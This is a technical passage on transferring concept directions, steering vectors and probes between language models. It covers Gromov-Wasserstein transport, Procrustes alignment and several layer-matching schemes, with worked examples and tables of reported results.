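Like soft matching between neurons, standard GW has to match every point in full. If the source model's stored states came from news articles and film reviews, and the target model's came only from news articles, GW would match the reviews to news articles and distort the other matches to make room for them. Partial GW transports only a chosen fraction of the mass, so it doesn't assume that every point has a counterpart.

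Unbalanced GW drops the assumption that the proportions are the same in both sets. If reviews make up 30% of one set and 10% of the other, standard GW has to match two thirds of the source reviews to something else. Unbalanced GW penalizes differences in mass instead of forbidding them, so all the reviews can be matched to reviews. Both variants are risky for concept directions, because the points they leave out or down-weight could be the few that express a rare concept.

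Fused GW drops the assumption that nothing can be compared across the two sets. It adds an ordinary transport cost, based on features that both sides share, to the GW cost:

(1 − α) Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼPᵢⱼ + α Σᵢₖ Σⱼₗ (Dᵢₖ − D′ⱼₗ)² PᵢⱼPₖₗ

For two language models, cᵢⱼ could be the difference in length between texts i and j. If a few paired texts are available, cᵢⱼ could also compare point i's similarities to those texts in one model with point j's similarities to them in the other. Seyedi and colleagues describe all three variants but don't test them on neural networks.

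### From a coupling to a concept direction

GW returns a table of matches between examples, not a map between spaces, so transferring a direction takes another step.

One way is to recompute the direction from the matched points. Suppose the n source points include labelled examples of the concept. The coupling gives source point i an average counterpart in the target model:

ŷᵢ = n Σⱼ Pᵢⱼyⱼ

Subtracting the average counterpart of the negative examples from that of the positive examples gives a steering vector. Individual matches can be wrong without doing harm, as long as positive examples are matched to target texts that also show the concept. A blurred coupling brings the two averages closer, and a uniform one makes their difference zero. The coupling can also transfer labels by giving each target point a weighted average of its matches' labels. One could then train a probe directly in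 the target model.

The other way is to treat the matches as weighted pairs and fit a rotation to them. Procrustes needs only the cross-product matrix, which for centred points becomes

C = Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ yⱼxᵢᵀ

The singular value decomposition C = USVᵀ gives the rotation Q = UVᵀ, as it does with known pairs. This rotation can transfer any direction, including one found on texts outside the matching. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use this step to extend a coupling between 20,000 words to the rest of the vocabulary. An unconstrained linear map fitted to the same matches could also correct for stretching, although wrong matches would bias it.

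### Procrustes with unknown pairs

One could also minimise Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ‖Qxᵢ − yⱼ‖² over both the rotation Q and the coupling P, which is Procrustes with an unknown pairing. Grave and colleagues (2019) and Alvarez-Melis, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2019) developed methods of this kind. The method alternates between the two steps already described, finding the best coupling for the current rotation and then the best rotation for that coupling. Pal, Sen and Wong (2025), in *On the Wasserstein alignment problem*, warn that a closely related procedure for aligning shapes often gets stuck if it starts from a poor alignment.

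The two approaches are easiest to compare when GW uses inner products instead of distances. Its objective is then

Σ (xᵢ·xₖ − yⱼ·yₗ)² PᵢⱼPₖₗ

with the sum over all four indices. Expanding the square gives three terms. The first depends only on the source points and their masses, and the second only on the target points and theirs. The third is

−2 Σ (xᵢ·xₖ)(yⱼ·yₗ) PᵢⱼPₖₗ = −2‖C‖²

where ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. Inner-product GW therefore looks for the coupling that makes Σₖ sₖ² as large as possible.

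In Procrustes with an unknown pairing, the best rotation for a fixed coupling leaves an error equal to a constant minus 2Σₖ sₖ, as with known pairs. The method therefore looks for the coupling that maximizes Σₖ sₖ, the nuclear norm of C. Again, the source model must be no wider than the target.

The squares make GW give the most weight to the directions in which the points spread most. Suppose the source and target both consist of the same four points, (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), which are the corners of a rectangle.

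| Matching | Singular values of C | Σ sₖ² (GW) | Σ sₖ (Procrustes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corners correct | 4, 1 | 17 | 5 |
| Left and right correct, top and bottom mixed evenly | 4, 0 | 16 | 4 |
| (2, −1) and (−2, 1) exchanged | 2, 2 | 8 | 4 |

Ignoring the short axis lowers the GW score by only 6% but the Procrustes score by 20%. A concept that explains little of the variance therefore has little influence on the matching, especially under GW, and noise in the large directions could easily outweigh it.

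As Pal and colleagues describe it, inner-product GW, like Procrustes, looks for a matrix that aligns the two sets, but it allows any matrix and penalizes its squared size. For a given coupling, the best such matrix is proportional to C, so GW keeps the singular values that Procrustes drops.

If both point clouds are Gaussian, GW matches their principal axes in order of variance, the widest to the widest, the next to the next, and so on. This is because, for any coupling, ‖C‖² is at most the sum of the products of the two models' variances along their principal axes, taken in decreasing order, and for Gaussians this matching reaches that limit. So if a concept lies along the third axis in one model and the fourth in the other, GW sends it to the wrong axis. *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* (Dandapanthula, Podkopaev and colleagues, 2026) gives a closed formula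 for the GW distance between centred Gaussians. It also uses GW to measure how much the embeddings of distilled language models differ, but it doesn't transfer any directions.

### When symmetry reverses a concept

Reversing the sign of any axis in the Gaussian example leaves the GW cost unchanged, so GW can't determine which end of an axis corresponds to which. The rectangle has the same problem, because four matchings preserve every distance between its corners and so have zero GW cost.

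| Matching | (2, 1) goes to | Direction (4, 0) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | (2, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Top and bottom exchanged | (2, −1) | (4, 0) |
| Left and right exchanged | (−2, 1) | (−4, 0) |
| Half-turn | (−2, −1) | (−4, 0) |

Suppose the points on the right express positive sentiment and those on the left negative sentiment. The concept direction is (4, 0), the average of the right-hand corners minus the average of the left-hand ones. Two of the four matchings reverse this direction, and under those two, steering toward positive sentiment would make the target model's output more negative. All four matchings are global minima, so a better solver wouldn't fix the problem.

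The algorithm also makes no progress on this example if it starts from a uniform coupling. Every corner has the same set of distances to the others, so all entries in the first cost table are equal and Sinkhorn returns the uniform coupling. Both problems are reasons to use random starts, but the starting point then determines the sign of the concept.

A few known pairs remove the ambiguity. A text that lies at (1, 0) in both models rules out the matchings that exchange left and right, which fixes the sign of this concept. A second text at (0, 1) also rules out exchanging top and bottom. A single pair at one of the corners would rule out both exchanges. With noisy data, a pair is useful only if it lies clearly on one side of the relevant axis. A few labelled examples in the target model would also show whether a transferred direction is reversed.

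Real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, but near-symmetry is enough to create wrong minima. Houry and colleagues matched two poses of a human body from 500 random starts and found 25 local minima, which correspond to exchanged body parts. The main pattern was left-right symmetry. The correct matching had the lowest cost and was reached from more starts than any other. For another pair of bodies, they used five known point matches, at the top of the head and the tips of the arms and legs, to start near the correct matching.

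Nobody knows how symmetric the hidden states of language models are in this sense. If the texts that express a concept vary in much the same way as those that don't, a matching could swap the two groups with little increase in the Gromov-Wasserstein objective.

### Evidence from word translation

No published study appears to have used GW to transfer a concept direction from one language model to another. The evidence comes from related problems where researchers know the correct matches and can hide them from the algorithm.

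Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola matched words across languages using one vector per word. They compared GW with a rotation fitted on 5,000 known translations and with an adversarial method by Conneau and colleagues (2018) that also needs no translations. The table shows the percentage of words for which the first suggested translation was correct, and the average running time on the same processor.

| Method | Known pairs | Minutes | English → Spanish | English → German | English → Russian | Russian → English |
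|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 5,000 | 3 | 81.2 | 73.6 | 51.7 | 63.7 |
| Adversarial | none | 957 | 81.7 | 74.0 | 52.4 | 61.4 |
| GW | none | 37 | 81.7 | 71.9 | 45.1 | 43.7 |

For Spanish and German, GW did about as well without any pairs as the rotation did with 5,000. It fell well behind for Russian, which differs more from English. The conditions were favourable because all the vectors came from the same training method applied to Wikipedia, which covers similar topics in each language.

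Results were much worse with vectors trained on less comparable texts. GW translated 49.2% of words correctly into Italian, 46.5% into German and 37.6% into Spanish, but only 18.3% into Finnish. An unpaired method by Artetxe and colleagues (2018) reached 33.5% for Finnish and did about as well as GW for the other three languages. Without normalised distances, GW's accuracy fell to 12.5% for Spanish and 6.8% for Finnish. *Geometry-aware Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Alignment of Word Embeddings* (2020) also reports a later unpaired method that does better than GW.

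Two language models from the same family may be more like the English and Spanish pair, since they learn from similar data in similar ways. But the word vectors give each word one fixed position, whereas hidden states also vary with context, topic and sentence length, which could make distances less comparable across models.

### Matching colours between people and models

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, tested how closely two sets of distances have to agree for GW to match them. They had 426 people with typical colour vision rate how different two colours looked, using pairs from a set of 93 colours, and averaged the ratings. They then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs from the colours' numerical codes. As a baseline, they computed distances in RGB and LAB, two standard three-number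 descriptions of colour. For each comparison with the human ratings, they ran GW 500 times and kept the result with the lowest objective value.

| Compared with human ratings | Correlation of distances | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Chance accuracy is 1.1%. LAB's distances correlate with human ratings almost as well as GPT-4's do, but GW matches hardly any of LAB's colours correctly. The correlation alone therefore can't predict whether GW will work. Murphy and Brostow's correlation of 0.76 between two language models' word cosines is about the same as GPT-4's here, but the LAB result shows that a correlation near this level doesn't guarantee correct matches.

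People with red-green colour blindness provide another test, because their colour space differs from that of people with typical vision mainly along one dimension. GW matched only 7.5% of colours correctly between the two groups. Distortion along one axis may therefore ruin the whole matching, even for concepts unrelated to that axis.

The match rate also counts a match to a similar colour as a failure. GW often made such matches for GPT-3.5, and they would have little effect on a direction averaged over many examples. The distances for GPT-4 came from its written answers, so the results don't show that its hidden states have the same geometry as human colour perception.

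### Matching images with text

In the comparison above, the exact solver matched all ten classes correctly for one pair of models. Schnaus and colleagues repeated the test with 32 vision models and 27 language models, and most combinations did better than the 10% expected by chance. The best DINOv2 model reached 80% with one language model and 100% with another language model and sharper images. How a vision model was trained mattered more than its size.

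Accuracy fell as the number of classes grew. Many combinations worked well with fewer than 40 classes, but the researchers had chosen those classes because their distances agreed in the two models. Choosing them this way requires knowing the correct pairs, so the results show that well-matched subsets exist but don't show that someone without the pairs could find them. Some classes made the matching worse whenever they were included, and the researchers expect abstract ideas such as "freedom of speech" to be especially difficult.

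They also tried a fully unpaired classifier. It grouped unlabelled images into ten clusters, matched the cluster centres to the ten class names and gave each image its cluster's name. It named 27% to 51% of the images correctly, depending on the models. Matching cluster centres might also suit concept transfer, since a few dozen centres are much easier to match than thousands of single texts, but the clusters would have to separate texts with the concept from texts without it.

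### An unpaired method without transport

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) matches text-embedding models without paired inputs or GW. These models turn a whole text into one vector. The paper's method, vec2vec, trains neural networks to map vectors from different models into a shared space, where the vectors for the same text nearly coincide.

When vec2vec translated vectors from the Granite model into the space of another model, the right text ranked first 99% of the time with GTR as the target and 95% of the time with GTE. With an optimal-transport baseline, the right text almost never ranked first. Its average rank was about 2,700, compared with about 4,100 when the vectors were left untranslated. Yet the baseline's vectors had an average cosine of 0.85 with the correct GTE vectors, almost the same as vec2vec's 0.87. A high cosine can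 come from what all vectors in a space have in common, so it is weak evidence that a method has matched the right texts.

Because vec2vec is non-linear, it doesn't turn a steering vector into a single vector in the other model. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aligns embeddings with linear transformations, which would carry a direction over in one step. Both methods work on embeddings of whole texts, which are trained so that similar texts lie close together. Hidden states in the middle of a language model aren't trained this way, so the distances between them may be less reliable for matching states across models.

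## Matching layers when the models differ in depth

Rotations, linear maps and couplings each connect one layer of the source model to one layer of the target. The rows of X and Y are hidden states at particular layers, so someone has to choose the two layers before fitting the map, and a different choice gives a different map. There are 512 possible pairs between a 16-layer model and a 32-layer model.

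Choosing a slightly wrong target layer may barely affect the fit. Each layer adds its update to the residual stream and passes on everything already there, so neighbouring layers have nearly the same states. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) cites work that found Procrustes similarities above 0.99 between adjacent layers of the same model. But a map can fit well at a layer where the concept direction is useless, either because the model may not have computed the concept yet or because too few layers remain for a steering vector to act through.

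### Relative depth and counting back from the output

The most common rule pairs layers at equal relative depth. With layers numbered from 0, target layer l_T gets the source layer

l_S = ⌊(L_S / L_T) · l_T⌋

where L_S and L_T are the numbers of layers and the brackets mean rounding down. Command-V, a method by Wang and colleagues (2026) for transferring steering interventions, uses this rule. Another rule counts back from the output, pairing the last layer with the last, the second-to-last with the second-to-last, and so on. Cache-to-Cache, a method by Fu and colleagues (2026) that passes internal states between models, pairs layers this way.

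Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. For these two models, the rules give the following pairs.

| Layer in the 1B model | 8B layers it supplies, relative depth | 8B layer it draws on, relative depth | 8B layer it draws on, counting back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 17 |
| 7 | 14 and 15 | 14 | 23 |
| 12 | 24 and 25 | 24 | 28 |
| 15 | 30 and 31 | 30 | 31 |

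A direction found at layer 12 of the small model can be transferred to layer 24 or 25 of the large one, since both fit equally well by relative depth. When transferring from the large model to the small one, matching by relative depth skips every odd-numbered layer of the large model, including the last. Matching by counting back from the last layer pairs the small model's first layer with the large model's seventeenth and leaves the large model's first 16 layers unmatched.

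Matching layers by relative depth assumes that both models reach the same stages of processing at the same fraction of their depth, while counting back from the last layer assumes that the deeper model's extra processing happens at the start. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained the same kind of feature map under both rules. From the 8B Llama to the 1B one, the mean squared error on activations scaled to variance 1 was 0.123 with relative depth and 0.148 with counting back. From the 8B model to the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, where the rules never differ by more than four layers, the errors were 0.156 and 0.164 respectively.

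Transfer can also work when layers are matched neither by relative depth nor by counting back from the last layer. Bello and colleagues paired layer 20 in Gemma 2 2B with layer 20 in the deeper Gemma 2 9B, which is earlier than the layer at the same relative depth and earlier still than the layer at the same distance from the end.

### Choosing layers by similarity

A rule that uses the data scores how similar the layers are and pairs each target layer with the source layer that scores highest. The usual score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), from Kornblith and colleagues (2019). For centred hidden states X and Y on the same inputs, its linear version is

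CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² again means the sum of squared entries. CKA lies between 0 and 1 and allows the two models to have different widths. It equals the cosine between the two Gram matrices when one reads each matrix as a long list of numbers. A score of 1 therefore means that the Gram matrices agree up to scale, which is also the condition for a perfect rotation. In the earlier example where the target model triples one axis, CKA is 0.85.

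The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared singular values of YᵀX, which is the quantity that inner-product Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) transport maximises. CKA therefore shares that method's bias toward high-variance directions, so a concept that explains little of the variance has almost no influence on which layers are paired.

When both Gram matrices have norm 1, the inner-product GW objective for the known pairing of inputs is proportional to 2 − 2·CKA. GW minimizes over all couplings, including the true one, so its minimum is never higher than that value. One could score layer pairs by this minimum when there are no paired inputs, but rearranging the inputs can make unrelated layers look alike. One would also have to solve a GW problem for each of the 512 layer pairs, and any of these runs could end in a local minimum.

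#### Why neighbouring layers are hard to tell apart

Gahtan and colleagues computed CKA between the layers of each of 16 language models on 10,000 passages of web text. The average score for adjacent layers ranged from 0.86 in Pythia-160M to 0.99 in two of the OLMo-2 models. If two target layers are that similar, any source layer will get nearly the same score with both, and noise may determine which one scores higher.

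Part of this similarity comes from the residual stream itself. Suppose every layer's update has the same covariance Σ and the updates are uncorrelated with one another. After i layers, the state is the sum of i updates, so its covariance is iΣ. A later state, after j layers, contains those same i updates, so the covariance between the two states is also iΣ. Substituting into the formula gives

CKA = i² / (i · j) = i/j

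The states after 2 and 3 layers then have a CKA of 0.67, and those after 30 and 31 layers have a CKA of 0.97, even though the updates are uncorrelated. Gahtan and colleagues compare trained models with this idealised case and find that the layers of most are even more alike, largely because their updates are correlated. A high CKA between neighbouring layers is therefore not evidence that they perform the same computation.

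Using too few inputs inflates CKA scores. Gahtan and colleagues got an average CKA of 0.09 for unrelated random states of width 1,024 with 10,000 inputs. The expected score for unrelated states with equal variance in every direction is about d/(n + d), where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. With width 4,096 and only 1,000 inputs, it would be about 0.80. The inflation is smaller for real hidden states, which vary mostly in far fewer directions than their width, but comparing layers on a few hundred texts is still risky. A corrected version of CKA exists, and it barely changes Gahtan and colleagues' results when there are enough inputs.

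Averaging hidden states over tokens can also distort the comparison. At layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's hidden state has a norm about 310 times that of a typical token's, so a single token can dominate the average for a whole passage.

#### Searching over pairs

One can also try many pairs of layers and keep the best. Sudakov and colleagues note that Huang and colleagues treated the pairing as a setting to tune. If the concept direction's source layer is already fixed, only the target layer has to be chosen, so a 32-layer target model has 32 candidates.

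The data needed to find the best layer match depends on how one defines "best". Prediction error on held-out text needs no concept labels, but it favours layers that are easy to predict over layers where the concept matters. Testing the transferred direction itself avoids that problem but requires labelled examples in the target model, which might be enough to compute a direction there without any transfer.

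### Multi-level optimal transport

Choosing the best partner separately for each layer can give many layers the same partner and leave others with none. Shah and Khosla (2025) instead match all the layers at once in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*. Their method solves two transport problems, one inside the other.

The inner problem couples the neurons of every source layer ℓ with those of every target layer m, as in soft matching, at a cost of one minus the correlation between two neurons. The lowest total cost for that pair of layers becomes the entry C_ℓm in a table with one row per source layer and one column per target layer. The outer problem then finds the coupling P of layers that minimises

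Σ_ℓm P_ℓm C_ℓm

Every row of P must sum to 1/L and every column to 1/M, where L and M are the numbers of layers in the two models. As with neurons, a layer needs to be matched to more than one layer only when L and M differ.

These constraints assume that all layers of a model matter equally and that each has a counterpart. Suppose a shallow model has two layers and a deep one has four, with these costs:

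| | Deep 0 | Deep 1 | Deep 2 | Deep 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shallow 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Layers 0, 1 and 2 of the deep model all resemble layer 0 of the shallow model. But each shallow layer has a mass of ½ and each deep layer a mass of ¼, so shallow layer 0 has room for only two of them. The optimal coupling therefore matches deep layer 2 to shallow layer 1, at three times the transport cost of matching it to shallow layer 0.

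For a 16-layer and a 32-layer model, the same constraints give each layer of the shallow model the mass of two layers of the deep one. If the coupling also keeps the layers in order, it has to pair shallow layer 0 with deep layers 0 and 1, shallow layer 1 with deep layers 2 and 3, and so on, which is the relative-depth rule. Shah and Khosla find that early layers match early ones and late layers match late ones. That order is a real result because nothing in the method requires it, but once the layers are in order, the even pace follows from the equal masses.

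To test the method, they predicted the activations of each neuron in one model from those in the other by averaging over the matched layers and neurons, then correlated the predictions with the neuron's actual activations on held-out sentences. The data came from 2,552 prompts, with hidden states averaged over tokens. One control shuffled the layer coupling but kept the neuron couplings, and the other matched each layer only to its single best match.

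| Models | Multi-level transport | Shuffled layers | Cheapest single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.511 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.524 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 |

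Multi-level transport has the highest correlation in all six rows, but shuffling the layers lowers it by only 0.01 to 0.05. In four of the six rows, the shuffled coupling still beats the single layer with the lowest transport cost. Shah and Khosla expected it to do fairly well because it still uses the best neuron matching for each pair of layers. Some of the method's advantage over a single layer may therefore come from averaging several noisy predictions, and only a small part from finding the right layers.

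The inner step also compares individual coordinates of the residual stream, which need not correspond between two models. A variant addresses this by fitting a rotation for each pair of layers. It alternates between solving for the neuron coupling and the Procrustes rotation, then recomputes the layer coupling from the remaining errors.

### MATCHA: layer weights that depend on the input

The rules and couplings so far use the same layer pairing for every text. Sudakov and colleagues train a network, MATCHA, that computes a new table of layer weights for each prompt. They take the hidden state of the prompt's last token at every source layer and stack these states as the rows of a matrix H. The table of weights is

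A = softmax(Q(HW_K)ᵀ / √k)

This is the attention formula from transformers, applied to layers instead of tokens. W_K is a learned matrix that turns each source layer's state into a key of length k. Q has one learned row, called a query, for each target layer, and Q is the same for all prompts. The inner product of a query and a key scores how useful that source layer is for that target layer. Softmax then makes the scores in each row positive and scales them to sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three source layers become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

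The product AH has one row per target layer, each a weighted average of source layers. The same feature map converts each row to the target model's width. It multiplies the rows by a learned matrix W to get Z = AHW, then adds a correction from a small non-linear network to give Z + FF(Z). Training adjusts all the parts together to minimise the squared error between the predicted and actual target states.

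MATCHA can average layers but can't subtract one from another, because the weights can't be negative, so it can't isolate what a single layer added to the residual stream. Like other non-linear maps, it also doesn't turn a steering vector into one fixed vector in the other model.

#### Retrieval across 42 pairs of models

Sudakov and colleagues trained MATCHA on every ordered pair of seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 1B to 8B parameters and 16 to 36 layers. The training data came from about 1,000 prompts in LIMA, a small collection of varied instructions, and the test used 300 others. They measured the quality of the predicted states in several ways:

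- Recall@1, or top-1 retrieval, is the share of prompts for which the actual target state closest to the prediction belongs to the same prompt.
- Precision@1 starts from the actual state and asks how often the closest prediction belongs to the same prompt.
- Jaccard@5 compares each prompt's five nearest neighbours in the source space with its five nearest among the predictions, dividing the number they share by the number in either set.
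- Token-Jaccard@5 makes the same kind of comparison after converting the states to next-token predictions.

Jaccard@5 doesn't use the target's states, so a map that only rotated the source states would get a perfect score even if the rotated states looked nothing like the target's. Recall and precision are more informative. With 300 test prompts, chance is about 0.003 for both.

The results below are in two groups, transfer from deeper to shallower models and transfer from shallower to deeper ones. Sudakov and colleagues label these groups "bigger to smaller" and "smaller to bigger", but they sorted the pairs by number of layers. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32, so transfer from the 3B model to the 8B one is in the "bigger to smaller" group. Of the 18 pairs in each group, 14 match the label by parameter count, three contradict it, and one consists of two 3B models.

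| Method | Recall, deeper → shallower | Recall, shallower → deeper | Recall, equal depth | Precision, deeper → shallower | Precision, shallower → deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Relative depth, MATCHA's feature map | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Counting back, MATCHA's feature map | 0.76 | – | 0.72 | 0.87 | – |
| CKA weights, MATCHA's feature map | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
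| Command-V (relative depth, linear maps) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Hierarchical optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The last row is an adaptation of Shah and Khosla's method.

#### What the gains come from

MATCHA outperforms Command-V, 0.85 to 0.62 and 0.81 to 0.63, but the two methods differ in both how they pair layers and how they map features. Command-V fits a separate regression for each pair of layers, with only one state per layer from each prompt. All seven models have more than 1,500 coordinates, so a regression on about 1,000 prompts can fit the training data exactly without capturing the true relation. MATCHA's shared map is trained on all the layers at once, which gives it 16 to 36 times as many examples. With that map, pairing layers by relative depth alone scores 0.76 and 0.69, so MATCHA's layer weights account for about 0.09 and 0.12 of its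 lead, and the feature map and its training account for the rest. The comparison does not include a rotation, which might have worked better with so few prompts.

Command-V's recall also varied widely around its average. It was 0.90 from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.38 from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Gemma-2-2B. On the Llama pair, relative depth with MATCHA's feature map reached 0.78, so a linear map may be enough within a family. MATCHA's gains over relative depth are also largest between families.

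Handling unequal depth doesn't seem to be the main source of MATCHA's advantage. Between models with the same number of layers, its lead over relative depth is 0.11, about as large as between models of different depths. (In that group, relative depth and counting back both pair each layer with the layer of the same number, so the gap of 0.01 between them shows how much the results vary with training settings alone.)

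Learning the pairing doesn't help much either if the pairing is the same for every prompt. A version of MATCHA that learned one table of layer weights for all prompts had an average recall of 0.71 over the 42 pairs, compared with 0.72 for relative depth and 0.83 for the full method, so the gain comes from letting the weights vary with the prompt. Sudakov and colleagues suggest that the correspondence between layers may depend on the input. But varying the weights also makes the map more flexible, which could improve the predictions even if the layers corresponded in the same way for every prompt.

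They also argue that the correspondence is many-to-many. On average, the learned tables follow the relative-depth line, with each target layer drawing on a band of source layers around it. Keeping only the source layer with the largest weight for each target layer made the results much worse, but they did this after training, so the feature map could not adapt. Matching by relative depth is a better comparison because it trains the feature map with one source layer per target layer, and the drop in results is much smaller.

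The weak result for CKA is little evidence of how well CKA can choose layers, because this baseline averages over nearly the whole model. It uses a softmax to turn the similarities into weights. CKA scores lie between 0 and 1, so unless one sharpens them first, the largest weight can be at most e ≈ 2.7 times the smallest. With 32 source layers, no layer can get more than about 8% of the weight. Picking the layer with the highest CKA might do much better.

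#### Is the test fair to optimal transport?

Hierarchical transport has a recall of only 0.04 but a precision of 0.40 to 0.43, so its predictions contain a good deal of information about which prompt they came from. Shrinkage could produce this pattern. Suppose three target states lie at −3, −1 and 4 on a line, and a method predicts −0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, which are in the right proportions but ten times too small. The closest actual state to every prediction is −1, so recall is one third. In the other direction, the closest predictions to −3 and 4 are the correct ones, but the closest prediction to −1 is −0.3 instead of −0.1, so precision is two thirds.

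Transport predicts each neuron by averaging over others, which shrinks differences between inputs. It also matches neurons by correlation, which ignores each neuron's mean and scale, and Shah and Khosla evaluate it by correlation too. The retrieval test instead uses squared distances in the target model's original units, which depend heavily on mean and scale. MATCHA trains on squared error, so the test suits it. The 0.04 result shows that raw transport predictions are poor substitutes for the target's states, but not that the method matched the wrong layers or neurons. Fitting a mean and a scale for each target neuron before testing would make the comparison fairer and would need no more paired data.

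A method can also have a lower squared error but worse retrieval. From Llama-3.2-1B to Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary neural network applied to all the source layers at once had a slightly lower validation error than MATCHA (0.091 against 0.093) but also a lower recall (0.67 against 0.81). Relative depth had the same recall as the network, with a much higher error of 0.134.

### Transferring a probe for wrong answers

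Applying one model's probe to another model's states tests usefulness more directly. Sudakov and colleagues trained linear probes to detect hallucination, defined here as a wrong answer to a trivia question, and kept the layer whose probe did best on validation data. They then converted the other model's states with each method and applied the probe without retraining it. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The arrows show the direction of conversion, so in the second column the deeper model's probe is applied to the shallower model's converted states.

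| Method | Deeper → shallower | Shallower → deeper | Equal depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.658 | 0.693 | 0.683 |
| Relative depth, MATCHA's feature map | 0.654 | 0.664 | 0.646 |
| Counting back, MATCHA's feature map | 0.634 | – | 0.647 |
| Hierarchical optimal transport | 0.639 | 0.652 | 0.642 |
| Command-V | 0.605 | 0.601 | 0.589 |
| CKA weights, MATCHA's feature map | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.549 |

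All of these probes are weak, and the methods differ much less than they do for retrieval. For transfer from deeper to shallower models, MATCHA and relative depth differ by less than the variation between training runs. MATCHA's lead is clearer in the other two groups, at 0.03 to 0.04.

Hierarchical transport beats Command-V in every column despite its recall of 0.04. This fits the shrinkage explanation, because AUROC depends only on the ranking of a linear probe's scores, which uniform shrinkage and constant offsets don't change. Retrieval is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer. Sudakov and colleagues also report that steering transferred better through MATCHA than through the other methods they compared.

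Even a perfect map might not transfer this kind of probe well, because the probe partly reflects what one particular model gets wrong, as does Sadeghi and Becker's direction for questions a model can't answer.

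## Which kinds of shared structure trained models have

A transfer can fail even with the right layers paired, because the two models may not share the structure the method relies on. Four claims about that structure are easy to confuse. The models may place the same inputs at the same relative distances, as Procrustes and Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) transport assume. They may have only the near neighbours of each input in common. The hidden states of one may be linearly predictable from those of the other, which is all an unconstrained linear map needs. Or both may have a direction for the concept but otherwise be quite different.

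If two sets of points have the same pairwise distances, they also have the same nearest neighbours, and a linear map takes one set to the other. Sets can share nearest neighbours without meeting the other two conditions. For example, points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1 and 10, but their relative distances differ, so no linear map takes one set to the other. A linear map can also change both distances and neighbours. Tripling the first coordinate of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) changes the nearest neighbour of (0, 0) from the second point to the third.

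### Does similarity grow with size?

Huh and colleagues' main evidence for convergence is that the better a language model predicts text, the more its hidden states for captions resemble a vision model's states for the matching images. Larger models usually predict text better, so this trend suggests that models become more alike as they grow. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that much of this trend comes from how researchers measure similarity.

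One problem is that having too few inputs inflates centred kernel alignment (CKA), and more so for wider models. This comparison used 1,024 image–caption pairs and a vision model of width 1,024. At those sizes, unrelated states that vary equally in every direction would score about 0.58 for a language model of width 2,048 and 0.67 for one of width 8,192. The other problem is that Huh and colleagues reported the best score over all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score because they have more pairs.

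To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that images no longer go with their own captions, recompute the score, and repeat this hundreds of times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the calibrated version of a score s is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if that is negative. A raw score of 0.70 with τ = 0.60 becomes 0.25. When the reported score is the best over all layers, they apply each shuffle to every layer and again take the best score, so that τ includes the advantage of searching.

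A repeat of Huh and colleagues' comparison used 12 language models and 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs. The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlates with the language model's performance rank.

| Similarity measure | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard small-sample correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
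| Shared neighbours among the 10 nearest | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours among the 100 nearest | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Correcting for chance barely changes the trend in shared neighbours. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, unrelated models of any width share only about 1% of their neighbours by chance, so there was little to correct. The trend in global similarity mostly disappears, although 0.45 and 0.39 are not zero. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, so some global similarity remains, but there is no longer good evidence that it grows with scale. Gröger and colleagues found much the same pattern with video and text, where the trend in shared neighbours appeared only with the larger video models.

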